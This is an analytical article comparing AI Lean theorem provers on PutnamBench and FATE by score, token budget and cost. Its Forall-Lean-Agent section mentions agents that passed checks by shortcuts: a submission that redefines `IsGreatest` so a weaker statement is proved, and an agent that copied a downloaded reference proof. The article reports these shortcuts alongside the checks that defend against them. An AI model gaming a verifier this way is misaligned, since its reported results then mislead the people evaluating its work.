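If the original plan was bad, a system that repeatedly splits lemmas can use up its whole budget on ones that were never going to help. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the entire plan open to revision. Its system runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters.

It begins with a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas leading up to the theorem, in which each lemma lists the others its proof may use. Separate provers work on the lemmas in parallel. When a prover fails, it reports whether the lemma seems false or merely too hard. The system then revises the blueprint to address the failures, keeps what it has already proved, and starts another round.

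Provers disproved at least one blueprint lemma on 292 of the 672 problems. One of these problems, from 1971, asks for a proof that a number c is a non-negative integer if 1ᶜ, 2ᶜ, 3ᶜ and so on are all integers. The blueprint included a lemma saying that a function f on the natural numbers must be a power function if its values are integers that never decrease and f(ab) = f(a)f(b) for all a and b. A prover found the exception, the function that is always zero. The next blueprint ruled it out by adding the condition that f(1) = 1.

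A lemma can also be true but too hard for the prover. In a problem from 1985, the system had to show that a polynomial x⁵ + … with five different integer roots has at least three non-zero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but it sketched an argument by cases in its report. If there are only two non-zero coefficients, the polynomial is x⁵ + axᵏ, and a different argument rules out each value of k. For instance, x⁵ + ax factors as x(x⁴ + a), which has at most three integer roots. The next blueprint gave each case its own lemma, and the provers proved them all in one round.

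With one blueprint per problem and up to 16 revisions, Goedel-Architect solved 508 of 672 problems (75.6%), only 200 of them with the initial blueprint. The design seems to account for much of this result, because the same DeepSeek model solved fewer problems when Chung and colleagues ran it as a single agent with Lean and a search tool. On a random sample of 200 problems, that agent solved 54.5% in 32 tries, compared with 76.0% for Goedel-Architect after eight revisions.

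Goedel-Architect can also start from an informal proof. With this "natural-language guidance" and four attempts per problem, its total rose to 597 (88.8%).

The table lists the main results available when Mistral announced Leanstral 1.5.

| System | Informal proof written in a separate step? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph (with GPT-5.2) | Not clear from the company's description | 668 of 672 |
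| Goedel-Architect, guided | Yes | 597 of 672 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | None described | 587 of 672 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | Yes | 580 of 660 |
| Goedel-Architect, unguided | No | 508 of 672 |
| Hilbert | Yes | 462 of 660 |
| AxProverBase | No, but it can search the web | 54.7% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean agent only | No | 359 of 660 |

### The seven-problem lead over Seed-Prover

Leanstral solved 587 of 672 problems (87.4%), and Seed-Prover solved 580 of 660 (87.9%). Leanstral solved seven more problems, but Seed-Prover solved a slightly higher percentage.

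The twelve extra problems are almost certainly those of the 2025 exam. Chen and colleagues say their 660 problems date from 1962 to 2024. Chung and colleagues took their formal statements of the 2025 problems from PutnamBench and solved seven of those problems in the run that gave their total of 508 out of 672.

In a separate run, Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 exam. This brings its total to 591 of 672, four more than Leanstral. The comparison is slightly unfair to Leanstral, because Seed-Prover could use up to 40 processor-days on each of these 12 problems instead of 10.

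The published solving times allow a rough correction. The slowest of the 11 solutions took nine hours, so if Seed-Prover worked at a steady rate, it needed at least 2.25 hours to use a quarter of its maximum budget. By then it had solved five of the problems. With its usual budget, it would therefore probably have solved between 5 and 11 of them, for a total of 585 to 591, a range that includes Leanstral's 587.

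One could instead compare the two systems on only the 660 problems that predate the 2025 exam, but Mistral doesn't give Leanstral's results by year. If Leanstral solved exactly seven of the 2025 problems, it would tie with Seed-Prover at 580 on the older ones, and if it solved more, it would fall behind. Leanstral probably solved at least seven, since Goedel-Architect solved seven without guidance in a run where it solved 79 fewer problems than Leanstral overall.

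The formal statements may not have been the same either. When Logical Intelligence announced Aleph's score of 668, it said that Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 of the statements and proposed corrections, which the PutnamBench team checked. *Seed-Prover 1.5* appeared in December 2025, before that announcement, so ByteDance's system was probably tested on some unprovable statements. If Mistral used the corrected versions six months later, up to 15 more problems were provable for Leanstral than for Seed-Prover. Seed-Prover's total of 580 is also slightly uncertain, since the January 2026 leaderboard that Requena and colleagues reproduce gives 581.

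The evidence supports a tie between Leanstral and Seed-Prover. That would be a good result for Leanstral, which is a single openly available model, whereas Seed-Prover is a closed system of three models.

### Do informal proofs make a comparison unfair?

Mistral compares Leanstral with Goedel-Architect's unguided score of 508 and sets aside the guided score of 597 on the grounds that the conditions differed. This choice has some merit, because an informal proof can contain most of the mathematics, leaving the Lean prover to fill in the details. Goedel-Architect accepts official solutions as input, and if the guidance came from one, the task would be closer to translation than to problem-solving.

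Guiding a prover with an informal proof can make a difference. Chung and colleagues studied nine competition problems, four of them from the 2025 Putnam, that their system had solved only with such guidance. They ran the system on each problem 4 to 12 times without guidance, and it never succeeded. With guidance and a similar number of runs, it solved every problem between one and four times. All nine were problems where guidance was already known to work, so the experiment doesn't measure the average benefit. The rise from 508 to 597 doesn't either, because the guided system also had four attempts instead of one.

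However, Chung and colleagues generated the guidance behind the 597 with a language model, either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For four problems in their separate report on the 2025 exam, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models wrote both the informal proofs and the Lean proofs, so someone using the system would not have to know how to solve the problem.

Seed-Prover takes a similar approach, in which a natural-language prover writes an informal proof before the Lean work begins, but Mistral includes it in the comparison without raising the same objection. ByteDance built this step into the main system, while Chung and colleagues made it optional and reported the results separately. If they had published only the guided score, the two systems would look alike in this respect.

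AxProverBase can search the web, where solutions to Putnam problems are easy to find. If it found one, that would be closer to human help than anything DeepSeek wrote for Goedel-Architect.

A consistent comparison could follow either of two rules. The first ranks complete systems, whichever models they contain, as long as nobody gives them a proof. Under this rule, guided Goedel-Architect beats Leanstral by ten problems, and Leanstral and Seed-Prover are about level. The second excludes any separate step for writing informal proofs. Leanstral then leads comfortably, because Goedel-Architect drops to 508 and Seed-Prover to 359, although both had smaller budgets than Leanstral in those runs. Mistral applies the second rule to Goedel-Architect and the first to Seed-Prover, which puts Leanstral ahead of both.

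The first rule makes more sense for someone who just wants a proof and doesn't care whether the system drafted the argument in English first. The second is useful for judging how well a model writes Lean without a ready-made plan. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a reasoning model may work out an informal argument in its own notes before it writes any code. Chen and colleagues say their Lean agent begins each attempt by reasoning in natural language.

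Mistral's other ground for setting provers aside is cost, which is its reason for discounting Aleph. The next section takes up that argument.

### Maestro and the newer coding agents

By October 2026, the best available scores were well above those in Mistral's comparison. Maestro, developed by researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and two American universities, goes further than Goedel-Architect in revising the whole plan. It assigns this revision to a coordinator, a language model that works on a problem from start to finish and has access to every part of the proof.

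Among the other agents, provers attempt individual lemmas, planners split the ones that are too hard, and explorers look for a different approach altogether. A prover that fails must report what it tried and whether it attributes the failure to a missing lemma or to the plan itself. The coordinator reads these reports as they arrive and may send a prover back with advice, add a fact that several lemmas need, or discard part of the plan.

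In one algebra problem, for example, most of the lemmas depended on a particular curve. When two of them failed, the coordinator traced both failures to the curve and replaced it with a simpler one. It discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which the provers had already proved, and the system finished the new proof 1.4 hours later. A simpler system that could only split lemmas chose a wrong construction on the same problem and never recovered.

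Li and colleagues tested Maestro with four models. They also ran each model without a coordinator in an ordinary coding agent, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Every system had one attempt per problem and no web access.

| Model | Coding agent alone | Maestro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 587 | 663 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 667 | 669 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 661 | 668 |
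| GPT-5.6 Sol | 661 | 669 |

The coding agents' scores are perhaps more striking than Maestro's. With a single attempt and no special system for planning proofs, Opus 4.8 solved 587 problems, as many as Leanstral solved with eight attempts. The three newer models each solved at least 74 more. Coding agents have improved very quickly. In G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, which dates its results to around December 2025, the best coding-agent set-up found 213 proofs.

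Maestro's coordinator helped Opus 4.8 solve 76 more problems, but helped Opus 5 solve only 2 more. Opus 5 already solved almost all of the problems without it, so PutnamBench can't show how much the coordinator helps that model.

Two of the statements were also impossible to prove. Maestro disproved the same two with every model, and Li and colleagues count these separately from the proofs. One is the 2017 problem with the missing brackets. The other, from 1974, concerns five points on a circle and should say that the sum of the distances between them is greatest exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version defines a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in a loop of equal steps. That definition also admits points that don't form a pentagon, such as two at corner A of an equilateral triangle, two at B and one at C, because the loop A, B, C, A, B and back to A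 has five equal steps.

A system could therefore prove at most 670 problems in this version. Maestro proved 669 with two of its models, leaving one undecided.

### Perfect scores

Some systems now have proofs for all 672 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph had proved them all by 25 August. In the process, Aleph corrected errors in 28 formal statements, which it could detect because it also had the original English text of each problem. The PutnamBench team accepted every correction. Since Aleph could prove all the statements by then, Li and colleagues probably tested Maestro on an older copy of the benchmark.

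Aleph's perfect score came from repeated runs. Logical Intelligence first gave each problem a limited budget, then raised the limit for the unsolved ones, and solved the last few in a follow-up run. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the system can solve a problem at all, but the score isn't comparable with Maestro's, which came from single attempts.

Lwin obtained the same total with Opus 5 in a system called Forall-Lean-Agent. One agent writes the proof, and an automatic checker tests it. A new agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning then reviews the proof, and the first agent revises it if the reviewer finds a fault. The reviewers approved 662 of the 672 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. Opus 5 had already solved 667 problems in an ordinary coding agent, so the review may have added little to the score. Lwin did not test the system without it.

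The checks also let Forall-Lean-Agent reject any submission that changes the meaning of a name in a problem's Lean statement. For example, some problems ask for the greatest element of a set, and their Lean statements use Mathlib's definition `IsGreatest`. If a submission adds its own `IsGreatest` that requires only that the element belong to the set, the theorem will look the same, but Lean will use the weaker definition.

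While developing the system, Lwin found that agents with an open internet connection could download public reference material, and one resulting proof was identical to the reference. The agents therefore worked on PutnamBench without general web access or the benchmark's own files, which include reference solutions. Mistral's post does not describe the restrictions on Leanstral. As with FLTEval, the training data for any of these models may also have included solutions.

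According to Lwin, two other entries had reached 672 on the PutnamBench leaderboard by 9 September. Humanfia used GPT-5.6 Sol, and NEAR AI used DeepSeek V4 in a simple agent with retries. Goedel-Architect had risen to 642, using eight blueprints per problem. These totals come from different versions of the statements and different budgets, so small gaps between them mean little.

NEAR AI's result is the most relevant to Leanstral because it used DeepSeek V4, which is also an open-weight model. NEAR AI didn't need a closed model to solve the 85 problems that Leanstral missed. But Leanstral is less than half the size of even the Flash version of DeepSeek V4, so it is easier to run on one's own machines.

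## Weighing results against token budget and cost

Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 PutnamBench problems with eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens each, and far fewer with smaller budgets. Mistral AI published results for several budgets. It also reported a cost of about $4 per problem, which it compared with $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5 and $54 to $68 for Aleph. These costs are hard to compare directly because the teams counted different things.

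### How a longer attempt becomes a proof

Suppose a model has to prove that 2ab is never greater than a² + b². It first tries `linarith`, a tactic that derives an inequality from known ones by adding and scaling them. Lean reports that `linarith` failed and shows the facts it had to work with. None of them concerns squares, so the model adds a lemma that does:

```
lemma square_form (a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by
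  have h : a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 = (a - b)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact sq_nonneg (a - b)

theorem double_product (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h := square_form a b
  linarith
```

Now `linarith` succeeds, and the lemma stays in the file for later use. Putnam proofs can take thousands of these steps. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph's 672 proofs average 924 lines, and it ran Lean's checker an average of 2,538 times per problem. The finished proof usually fits in a model's context window, but the record of failed attempts may not, so Leanstral's scaffold summarizes the context.

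Requena and colleagues sorted AxProverBase's failed attempts by the first error in each. When they gave the agent better notes and search tools, errors from names that don't exist fell by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, while the number of "unsolved goals" errors hardly changed. Unsolved goals are the most informative errors, because the code around them is mostly sound and Lean shows exactly what is left to prove. The agent was therefore spending less of its budget on naming and syntax mistakes and more on the mathematics.

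Memory of earlier attempts also affects results and cost. When AxProverBase could see only its latest attempt, it tended to repeat old mistakes, and extra rounds helped less and less. When it wrote its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost, than when it was shown its last five attempts in full. Leanstral's compaction summaries serve a similar purpose, though Mistral did not publish a test with compaction switched off.

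Longer attempts don't necessarily produce better results. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the agent's results improved during reinforcement learning while its average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. A larger budget only helps if the model can still make progress late in an attempt.

### The token-budget curve

Mistral raised the budget per attempt from 25,000 tokens to 4 million and reported the number of problems solved at four budgets. The second and fourth columns are calculated from its figures.

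| Budget per attempt | Most tokens in eight attempts | Problems solved | Extra problems per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 400,000 | 44 | |
| 200,000 | 1.6 million | 244 | 100 |
| 1 million | 8 million | 493 | 107 |
| 4 million | 32 million | 587 | 47 |

The step from 200,000 to 1 million is a fivefold increase, or about 2.32 doublings, so the 249 extra problems work out to about 107 per doubling. The other two steps are exactly two doublings each.

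Each doubling therefore added about 100 problems up to a budget of 1 million tokens, and less than half as many after that, but fewer unsolved problems remained by then. Each doubling solved about 31% of the remaining problems, both between 200,000 and 1 million tokens and between 1 million and 4 million. By this measure, extra tokens helped Leanstral as much at the end of the curve as in the middle.

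If the same rate held for one more doubling, a budget of 8 million tokens would add about 26 solved problems. The real number could well be lower, because the 85 unsolved problems are presumably the hardest and a few may have faulty statements.

The token budget in the table's second row is also about the size of the context window that Mistral recommends. Leanstral solved 244 PutnamBench problems within that budget. It solved the other 343, more than half of its total, only when an attempt could continue past a single window through compactions.

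Mistral kept the number of attempts at eight throughout, so the curve doesn't show how best to divide a token budget, such as whether one attempt of 4 million tokens would do better than eight of 500,000. Spreading tokens over many attempts can work badly. When Chung and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a single agent with up to 32 attempts per problem, it used as many as 100 million tokens on some problems and still solved only 54.5% of their sample.

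### Is this the strongest scaling of any Lean prover?

Test-time scaling is the improvement a system gets from more computation when it runs, rather than from more training. Mistral calls Leanstral's "the strongest test-time scaling we have seen" from a formal-reasoning model. Goedel-Architect is an obvious rival to compare it with, because Chung and colleagues also published a scaling curve, which rises from 200 problems solved with the first plan to 508 after 16 revisions.

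If the first plan counts as one pass and each revision as another, Goedel-Architect gained about 75 problems per doubling of passes. Leanstral gained about 79 per doubling of tokens per attempt as it went from 244 problems solved to 587. These rates aren't directly comparable, because plan revisions vary enormously in size. By default, Goedel-Architect can use up to 65,536 tokens on each try at a lemma, with four tries per lemma, so a plan with ten lemmas could use 2.6 million tokens before the first revision. Later revisions can use far fewer tokens because the system keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

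Chung and colleagues also measured token use directly, on a sample of 200 problems. Goedel-Architect solved half of them within about 7 million tokens per problem. Interpolating between the points on Leanstral's curve suggests it would solve half of PutnamBench with about 360,000 tokens per attempt, or 2.9 million over eight attempts, which is less than half as many as Goedel-Architect used.

But the two teams probably counted tokens differently. An agent's software sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. Chung and colleagues count this input as well as the output. Mistral doesn't explain its method in the post, but its AVL-tree proof used 2.7 million tokens over 22 compactions, or about 117,000 between compactions. If the context window was nearly full at each compaction, counting all the rereading would give a much higher total,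 so Mistral probably counted each token once. In AxProverBase's runs, about 70% of the tokens were input. With a similar split, Goedel-Architect's 7 million would include only about 2 million tokens of new output, and Leanstral's advantage could disappear.

Seed-Prover's Lean agent working alone is a closer match. Each of its eight attempts per problem could use about 512,000 tokens, and it solved 54% of its 660 problems. Judging by its curve, Leanstral would solve about 390 of 672 problems, or 58%, at the same budget. The difference in budget therefore seems to explain most of the large gap between the two agents' published scores. Leanstral keeps improving up to 4 million tokens, but ByteDance hasn't published a run of its agent at that length.

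Aleph's results are harder to reconcile with Mistral's claim. Logical Intelligence first set a limit of $100 per problem, and Aleph solved 500 of 660. A second run allowed another $300 on each problem still unsolved, a fourfold increase in the total limit. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph then solved 137 of the remaining 172 problems, or 80%. Leanstral solved 94 of its remaining 179, or 53%, with its last fourfold increase. The higher limit wasn't the only thing that helped Aleph, since the company also switched to more expensive models for the second run and Aleph corrected 15 faulty statements along the way. Twelve of the 172 problems also came from the 2025 exam, and Aleph had not tried them before.

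Even the number of attempts can be misleading. Rute pointed out in January 2026 that some teams count every model call as an attempt in pass@k, while others count a whole run with thousands of calls as one. Hilbert's leaderboard entry therefore shows 1,840 attempts and Aleph's shows one, although Rute considers their methods and computing budgets similar.

Mistral has good evidence that Leanstral can use very long attempts, which is impressive for a model of its size, but it lacks good evidence that no other prover scales better.

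### What each cost figure includes

The table compares the published costs. An API charge is what a company bills for use of its hosted model, usually by the token.

| System | Problems solved | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | About $4 per problem | Mistral's figure, with no method given in the post |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | $300 or more per problem | Mistral's estimate for a budget of 10 H20-days |
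| Aleph, December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54.23 per solved problem | Earlier failed runs on solved problems, but nothing for the 35 unsolved ones |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $67.93 per solved problem | The same, with four problems unsolved |
| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $73.98 per solved problem | All runs, except those before a statement was corrected |
| AxProverBase | 54.7% | $12.60 per problem | Average over five benchmarks, failures included |
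| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | About $244 per problem | Chung and colleagues' estimate for a single run, based on successful proofs only |
| Goedel-Architect, unguided | 508 of 672 | $0.44 per problem | API charges of $294 in all, failures included |
| Goedel-Architect, guided | 597 of 672 | $1.47 per problem (calculated) | API charges of $985.67 in all, failures included |

Two of these costs don't quite match the scores beside them. Hilbert needed far more sampling than one run to reach 462, so $244 is too low for that score. AxProverBase's $12.60 is an average across five benchmarks, including easier ones. It used the most tokens per problem on PutnamBench, 1.4 million on average, so its cost there was probably higher, at about $20 if the average weights all five benchmarks equally.

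Mistral's $4 figure could mean several things. If it is the average cost of eight attempts at a problem, across all 672 problems, the whole run cost about $2,700. The attempts at the 85 unsolved problems alone would have used 2.7 billion tokens if each ran to its limit, so the price can't have been much above $1 per million tokens. If the $4 is for a single attempt, eight would cost $32, and Leanstral would still be cheaper than Aleph, but by a much smaller margin.

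### Checking the $300 estimate for Seed-Prover

ByteDance doesn't give a dollar price for Seed-Prover's budget of 10 H20-days per problem. Ten days on one Nvidia H20 processor is 240 hours, so Mistral's figure of $300 per problem implies a rental price of $1.25 an hour.

It matters more whether a typical problem used the whole budget. Seed-Prover found most of its proofs in the first few hours of a search that could last more than two days. If it stopped working on a problem once it had a proof, as one would expect, the average cost would be well below $300.

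The 80 problems that Seed-Prover didn't solve give a rough lower limit on its average cost per problem. If each used its full $300, they cost $24,000 in total, or about $36 for each of the 660 problems, before counting the cost of those it solved. At Mistral's implied rental price, the average was therefore between $36 and $300, or 9 to 75 times Leanstral's $4. Mistral is right that Leanstral was much cheaper, but the 75-fold difference compares what looks like an average for Leanstral with a maximum for Seed-Prover.

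### The cost of failure

Failed attempts can make up most of the cost. Goedel-Architect's unguided run cost about $0.21 for each problem it solved and $1.14 for each one it didn't, so its 164 failures account for about $187 of the $294 total.

Logical Intelligence's early reports leave out the cost of failed attempts. In the first run, Aleph's 500 solutions cost $11,669, or $23.39 each. The 160 unsolved problems could have added $16,000 at the limit of $100 per problem, which would raise the cost per solved problem to about $55.

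The last few problems are also the most expensive. The totals in Logical Intelligence's reports imply that Aleph's next 137 solutions cost about $167 each. Logical Intelligence says 31 more, solved in the third run, averaged $349. The final four added about $4,300, or nearly $1,100 each. A prover that stops at 587 problems avoids most of this expense, so comparing Leanstral's $4 with Aleph's $68 makes Aleph look worse for solving harder problems.

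Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, describe two fairer ways to compare provers. One compares results under the same spending limit, and the other compares the cost of reaching the same success rate. They measure cost in money because different kinds of tokens have different prices. In their tests on proofs about programs, they ran rival provers on the same language models with the same limits.

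The published figures allow a rough version of the second comparison. Aleph's cheapest route to 587 solutions, its first 500 plus the cheapest 87 of the next 137, would have cost at most $45 per solution. Leanstral's $4 per problem works out at about $4.60 per solved problem. Aleph therefore cost up to about ten times as much for the same number of solutions, not counting the cost of its failures.

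### Goedel-Architect is cheaper than Leanstral

Mistral's cost argument for setting aside higher-ranked provers doesn't apply to Goedel-Architect. With guidance, Goedel-Architect solved ten more problems than Leanstral and cost $985.67, compared with about $2,700 for Leanstral.

It is unclear whether the $985.67 includes the cost of writing the informal proofs. If it doesn't, those proofs would have to cost another $1,700 to bring the total up to Leanstral's. The $985.67 may also leave out the $294 that Chung and colleagues spent on the unguided run. Adding that would bring the cost to $1.90 per problem, still less than half of Leanstral's.

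Without guidance, Goedel-Architect solved 79 fewer problems than Leanstral but cost only about a ninth as much. Matching that cost, $0.44, with eight attempts would require cutting Leanstral's token budget at least ninefold, to 440,000 or less per attempt. Leanstral's curve suggests it would then solve at most about 370 problems, compared with 508 for Goedel-Architect, so its advantage over the unguided system depends on spending more.

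These comparisons use the prices each team reported, and prices can change even if the prover doesn't. Goedel-Architect's cost, for example, depends on the API price of DeepSeek's models. A company may also charge more or less than a model costs to run, so a low API bill doesn't prove that a system uses little computing.

### Costs of the newest coding agents

Li and colleagues don't give dollar costs for Maestro or the plain coding agents they compared it with. They counted output tokens, but only on FATE-X's algebra problems. They ran each plain agent three times and called a problem easy if all three runs solved it, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did. The table gives the median number of output tokens for problems Maestro solved.

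| Difficulty | Model | Plain coding agent | Maestro, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Claude Fable 5 | 96,000 (one run) | 113,000 |
| Easy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24,000 (one run) | 20,000 |
| Medium | Claude Fable 5 | 543,000 (three runs) | 482,000 |
| Medium | GPT-5.6 Sol | 240,000 (three runs) | 173,000 |
| Hard | Claude Fable 5 | No solutions | 2.0 million |
| Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | No solutions | 872,000 |

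Maestro's coordinator adds little cost on easy problems, and on medium ones it costs somewhat less than running the plain agent again. On hard problems it uses many more tokens, but repeated runs of the plain agent didn't solve those problems.

Most Putnam problems are probably easy for these models by this definition, since each plain agent solved 661 of the 672 in one run. If a typical one takes as much output as an easy FATE-X problem, Claude Fable 5 would write about 96,000 tokens. That output would cost less than $4 at any price below about $42 per million tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's output would stay under $4 at even higher prices. Input tokens would add to the cost, perhaps substantially. Still, one run of a much larger model could cost about as much as eight long attempts with Leanstral, because the larger model finds a proof with far less text.

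### What a user would pay

At launch, Mistral offered Leanstral 1.5 through a free endpoint (an online service that programs can call), so a user's bill for a Putnam problem would have been zero instead of $4. That saving may not last. Mistral retired the hosted March model 106 days after releasing it and deprecated Leanstral 1.5 after 91 days. Users also can't tell from a free price how much computing the model needs, which matters to anyone who has to pay for it later.

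Open weights let users keep and run their own copy of the model, but they have to supply the hardware. Mistral AI's sample command uses four processors. If each cost $1.25 an hour, the rate implied by the Seed-Prover estimate, the machine would cost $5 an hour, even when idle.

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one attempt using the full 4 million tokens would take about 11 hours and cost $56. Running eight attempts at once would cost little more if the machine could maintain that speed for each, and a laboratory with hundreds of theorems to prove could keep it constantly busy. Someone with a single theorem might pay many times Mistral's $4 for the same model, and would probably do better to pay for access by the token.

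## Comparing results on algebra and olympiad problems

Leanstral 1.5 solved 87 of 100 problems on FATE-H and 34 of 100 on FATE-X, two sets of advanced algebra problems. It beat Seed-Prover 1.5 by one problem on FATE-X, but another system had solved 96 of the FATE-H problems by February 2026. Mistral AI nonetheless presents both scores as a new state of the art. Leanstral 1.5 also solved every problem in miniF2F, an older set of mostly school-level competition problems that is now too easy to separate the best provers.

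### What the FATE problems ask

Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *FATE* (Formal Algebra Theorem Evaluation) that competitions reward clever tricks, whereas modern mathematics depends more on general theories. They took their problems from more than 20 textbooks, university exams and research sources. FATE-H is at the level of a graduate course, and FATE-X is at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

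One FATE-H problem asks for a proof that the group ℤ₃ × ℤ₉ has exactly 108 automorphisms. The group consists of 27 pairs (x, y), where x runs from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 8. Adding two pairs means adding the x's and the y's separately, with the x's wrapping around to 0 after 2 and the y's after 8. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the 27 pairs that preserves addition, meaning that if it sends p to p′ and q to q′, it sends p + q to p′ + q′.

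Every pair is a sum of copies of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an automorphism depends only on where it sends those two. Repeatedly adding (0, 1) to itself takes nine steps to return to (0, 0), so its image (x, y) must take nine steps too. There are 18 such images, because x can be anything and y can be any of the six numbers not divisible by 3. The image of (1, 0) must return after three steps. Eight pairs do this, but two of them are multiples of the image of (0, 1), which leaves six. The total is 18 × 6 = 108.

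One way to state the problem in Lean is:

```
theorem aut_count :
    Nat.card ((ZMod 3 × ZMod 9) ≃+ (ZMod 3 × ZMod 9)) = 108 := by sorry
```

Here `ZMod 9` is Mathlib's name for the numbers 0 to 8, with arithmetic that wraps around at 9, and `≃+` stands for the rearrangements that preserve addition. Lean can't test every rearrangement, because 27 pairs can be rearranged in about 10²⁸ ways. The prover has to write out the counting argument, and each step needs either a theorem from Mathlib or a new proof.

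FATE-X often goes beyond what Mathlib contains. For 38 of its problems, Jiang and colleagues had to add new definitions, an average of 2.4 per problem. Mathlib has no theorems about these concepts, so a prover may have to prove basic facts about them before starting on the problem. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested rarely proved such facts.

For a human baseline, the same team gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra two and a half hours to solve five problems each. They solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems. Leanstral's scores are higher, but the people had a time limit and wrote ordinary proofs instead of Lean code, so the two sets of scores measure different things.

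### Why knowledge of the library matters

When Jiang and colleagues tested eight models in 2025, the best solved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X, even with 64 attempts per problem. The models had to write each proof without feedback from Lean. Most worked out an informal proof first, and experts graded some of these separately. DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were correct for 71 of the FATE-H problems, but it produced no valid Lean proofs. In 70 of those 71 cases, it invented or misused Mathlib definitions and theorems. Misunderstandings of Lean itself were just as common.

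Competition problems need less of Mathlib, since they are meant to be solvable with a few standard facts and a good idea. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that ByteDance's agent searched Mathlib about 10 times per attempt on FATE-H, but only once or twice on Putnam problems. Later in training, the agent searched less while solving more problems, which the team interprets as a sign that the model had learned parts of the library.

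*M2F* (2026) provides a small but direct test. Its system, described below, solved 96 FATE-H problems on its own. It solved one more when the researchers gave it the names of 31 Mathlib declarations, each with a one-sentence description, without giving it any proofs or changing anything else.

Researchers now also use FATE-H to test library search tools. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) compares several of them in the same proving system to see which leads to the most proofs. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) does much the same with Claude Code, and includes a version with no semantic search tool. A run of all 100 problems cost about $90 with the new search tool and $94 without one, though a limit of $1 per problem left little room for costs to differ.

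FATE scores therefore measure mathematical ability, knowledge of Mathlib and access to good search tools together. They also depend on the version of Mathlib. A newer version may contain a theorem that an earlier prover had to prove, but a model trained on older code may use names that no longer exist. On a sample of Putnam problems, Requena and colleagues traced 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors to bad imports, compared with about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral AI does not say in its post which search tools or Mathlib version Leanstral had for the FATE problems.

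### The published FATE scores

The table lists scores from before or around Leanstral 1.5's release.

| System | Effort per problem | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2F | Repeated patches and new plans, within a fixed budget | 96 | None reported |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Not given in the post | 87 | 34 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | Up to 10 H20-days | 80 | 33 |
| AxProverBase (with Claude Opus 4.5) | One run of up to 50 revisions | 66 | 24 |
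| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean agent only | Eight attempts of up to eight rounds | 57 | 10 |
| Best models in the 2025 tests | 64 attempts without feedback | 3 | 0 |

M2F solved nine more FATE-H problems than Leanstral 1.5 and did so five months earlier, although Mistral claims the best result. M2F is mainly meant for turning whole textbooks into Lean, but its proving stage also works on its own. That stage uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to plan a proof and propose small edits, and keeps an edit only if Lean confirms that it removed an error or filled a gap. After ten failed edits, it revises the plan. M2F's cost on FATE-H is unknown, so Leanstral may still be the cheaper way to get a score in this range.

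Mistral AI says it also compared Leanstral with Goedel-Architect on FATE, but the text of its post gives no score for Goedel-Architect. The score can't have come from the system's own paper, because FATE isn't among the five benchmarks on which Chung and colleagues report results. Mistral may have run the system itself.

AxProverBase's results suggest that general-purpose models have an advantage in advanced algebra. On PutnamBench, AxProverBase scored 54.7% and Seed-Prover's Lean agent 54.4%. On FATE-X, AxProverBase solved 24 problems and the agent 10, although the agent had eight attempts. AxProverBase's model, Claude Opus 4.5, may have learned more algebra, but AxProverBase could also search the web, and many of the problems come from well-known textbooks.

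Seed-Prover's planning models added 23 problems to the agent's score on each benchmark, more than tripling its score on FATE-X. Leanstral reached a similar score with one model and no separate planner, which is the more impressive part of its result.

### How much a small lead means

A score out of 100 depends partly on which 100 problems the benchmark happens to contain. Suppose a prover can solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind. On n of these problems chosen at random, its score has a standard error of

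√(p(1 − p) / n)

About two-thirds of such scores fall within one standard error of p, and about 95% fall within two. For Leanstral's FATE-X score, p = 0.34 and n = 100 give a standard error of 0.047, or about 5 percentage points. For its FATE-H score, the standard error is about 3 points.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If we treat the two provers' results as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

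| Benchmark | Leanstral 1.5 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5.2 |
| FATE-X | 34 | 33 | 1 | 6.7 |

The FATE-X lead is far too small to show which prover is better. The FATE-H lead is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good provers would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time, so the result favours Leanstral but doesn't establish that it is the better prover.

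Scores also vary by chance between runs on the same problems. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly on FATE-X in an ordinary coding agent. It solved 66 problems on average and 70 in its best run, so at least one run must have solved 64 or fewer. A second run of Leanstral or Seed-Prover could easily reverse a one-problem lead.

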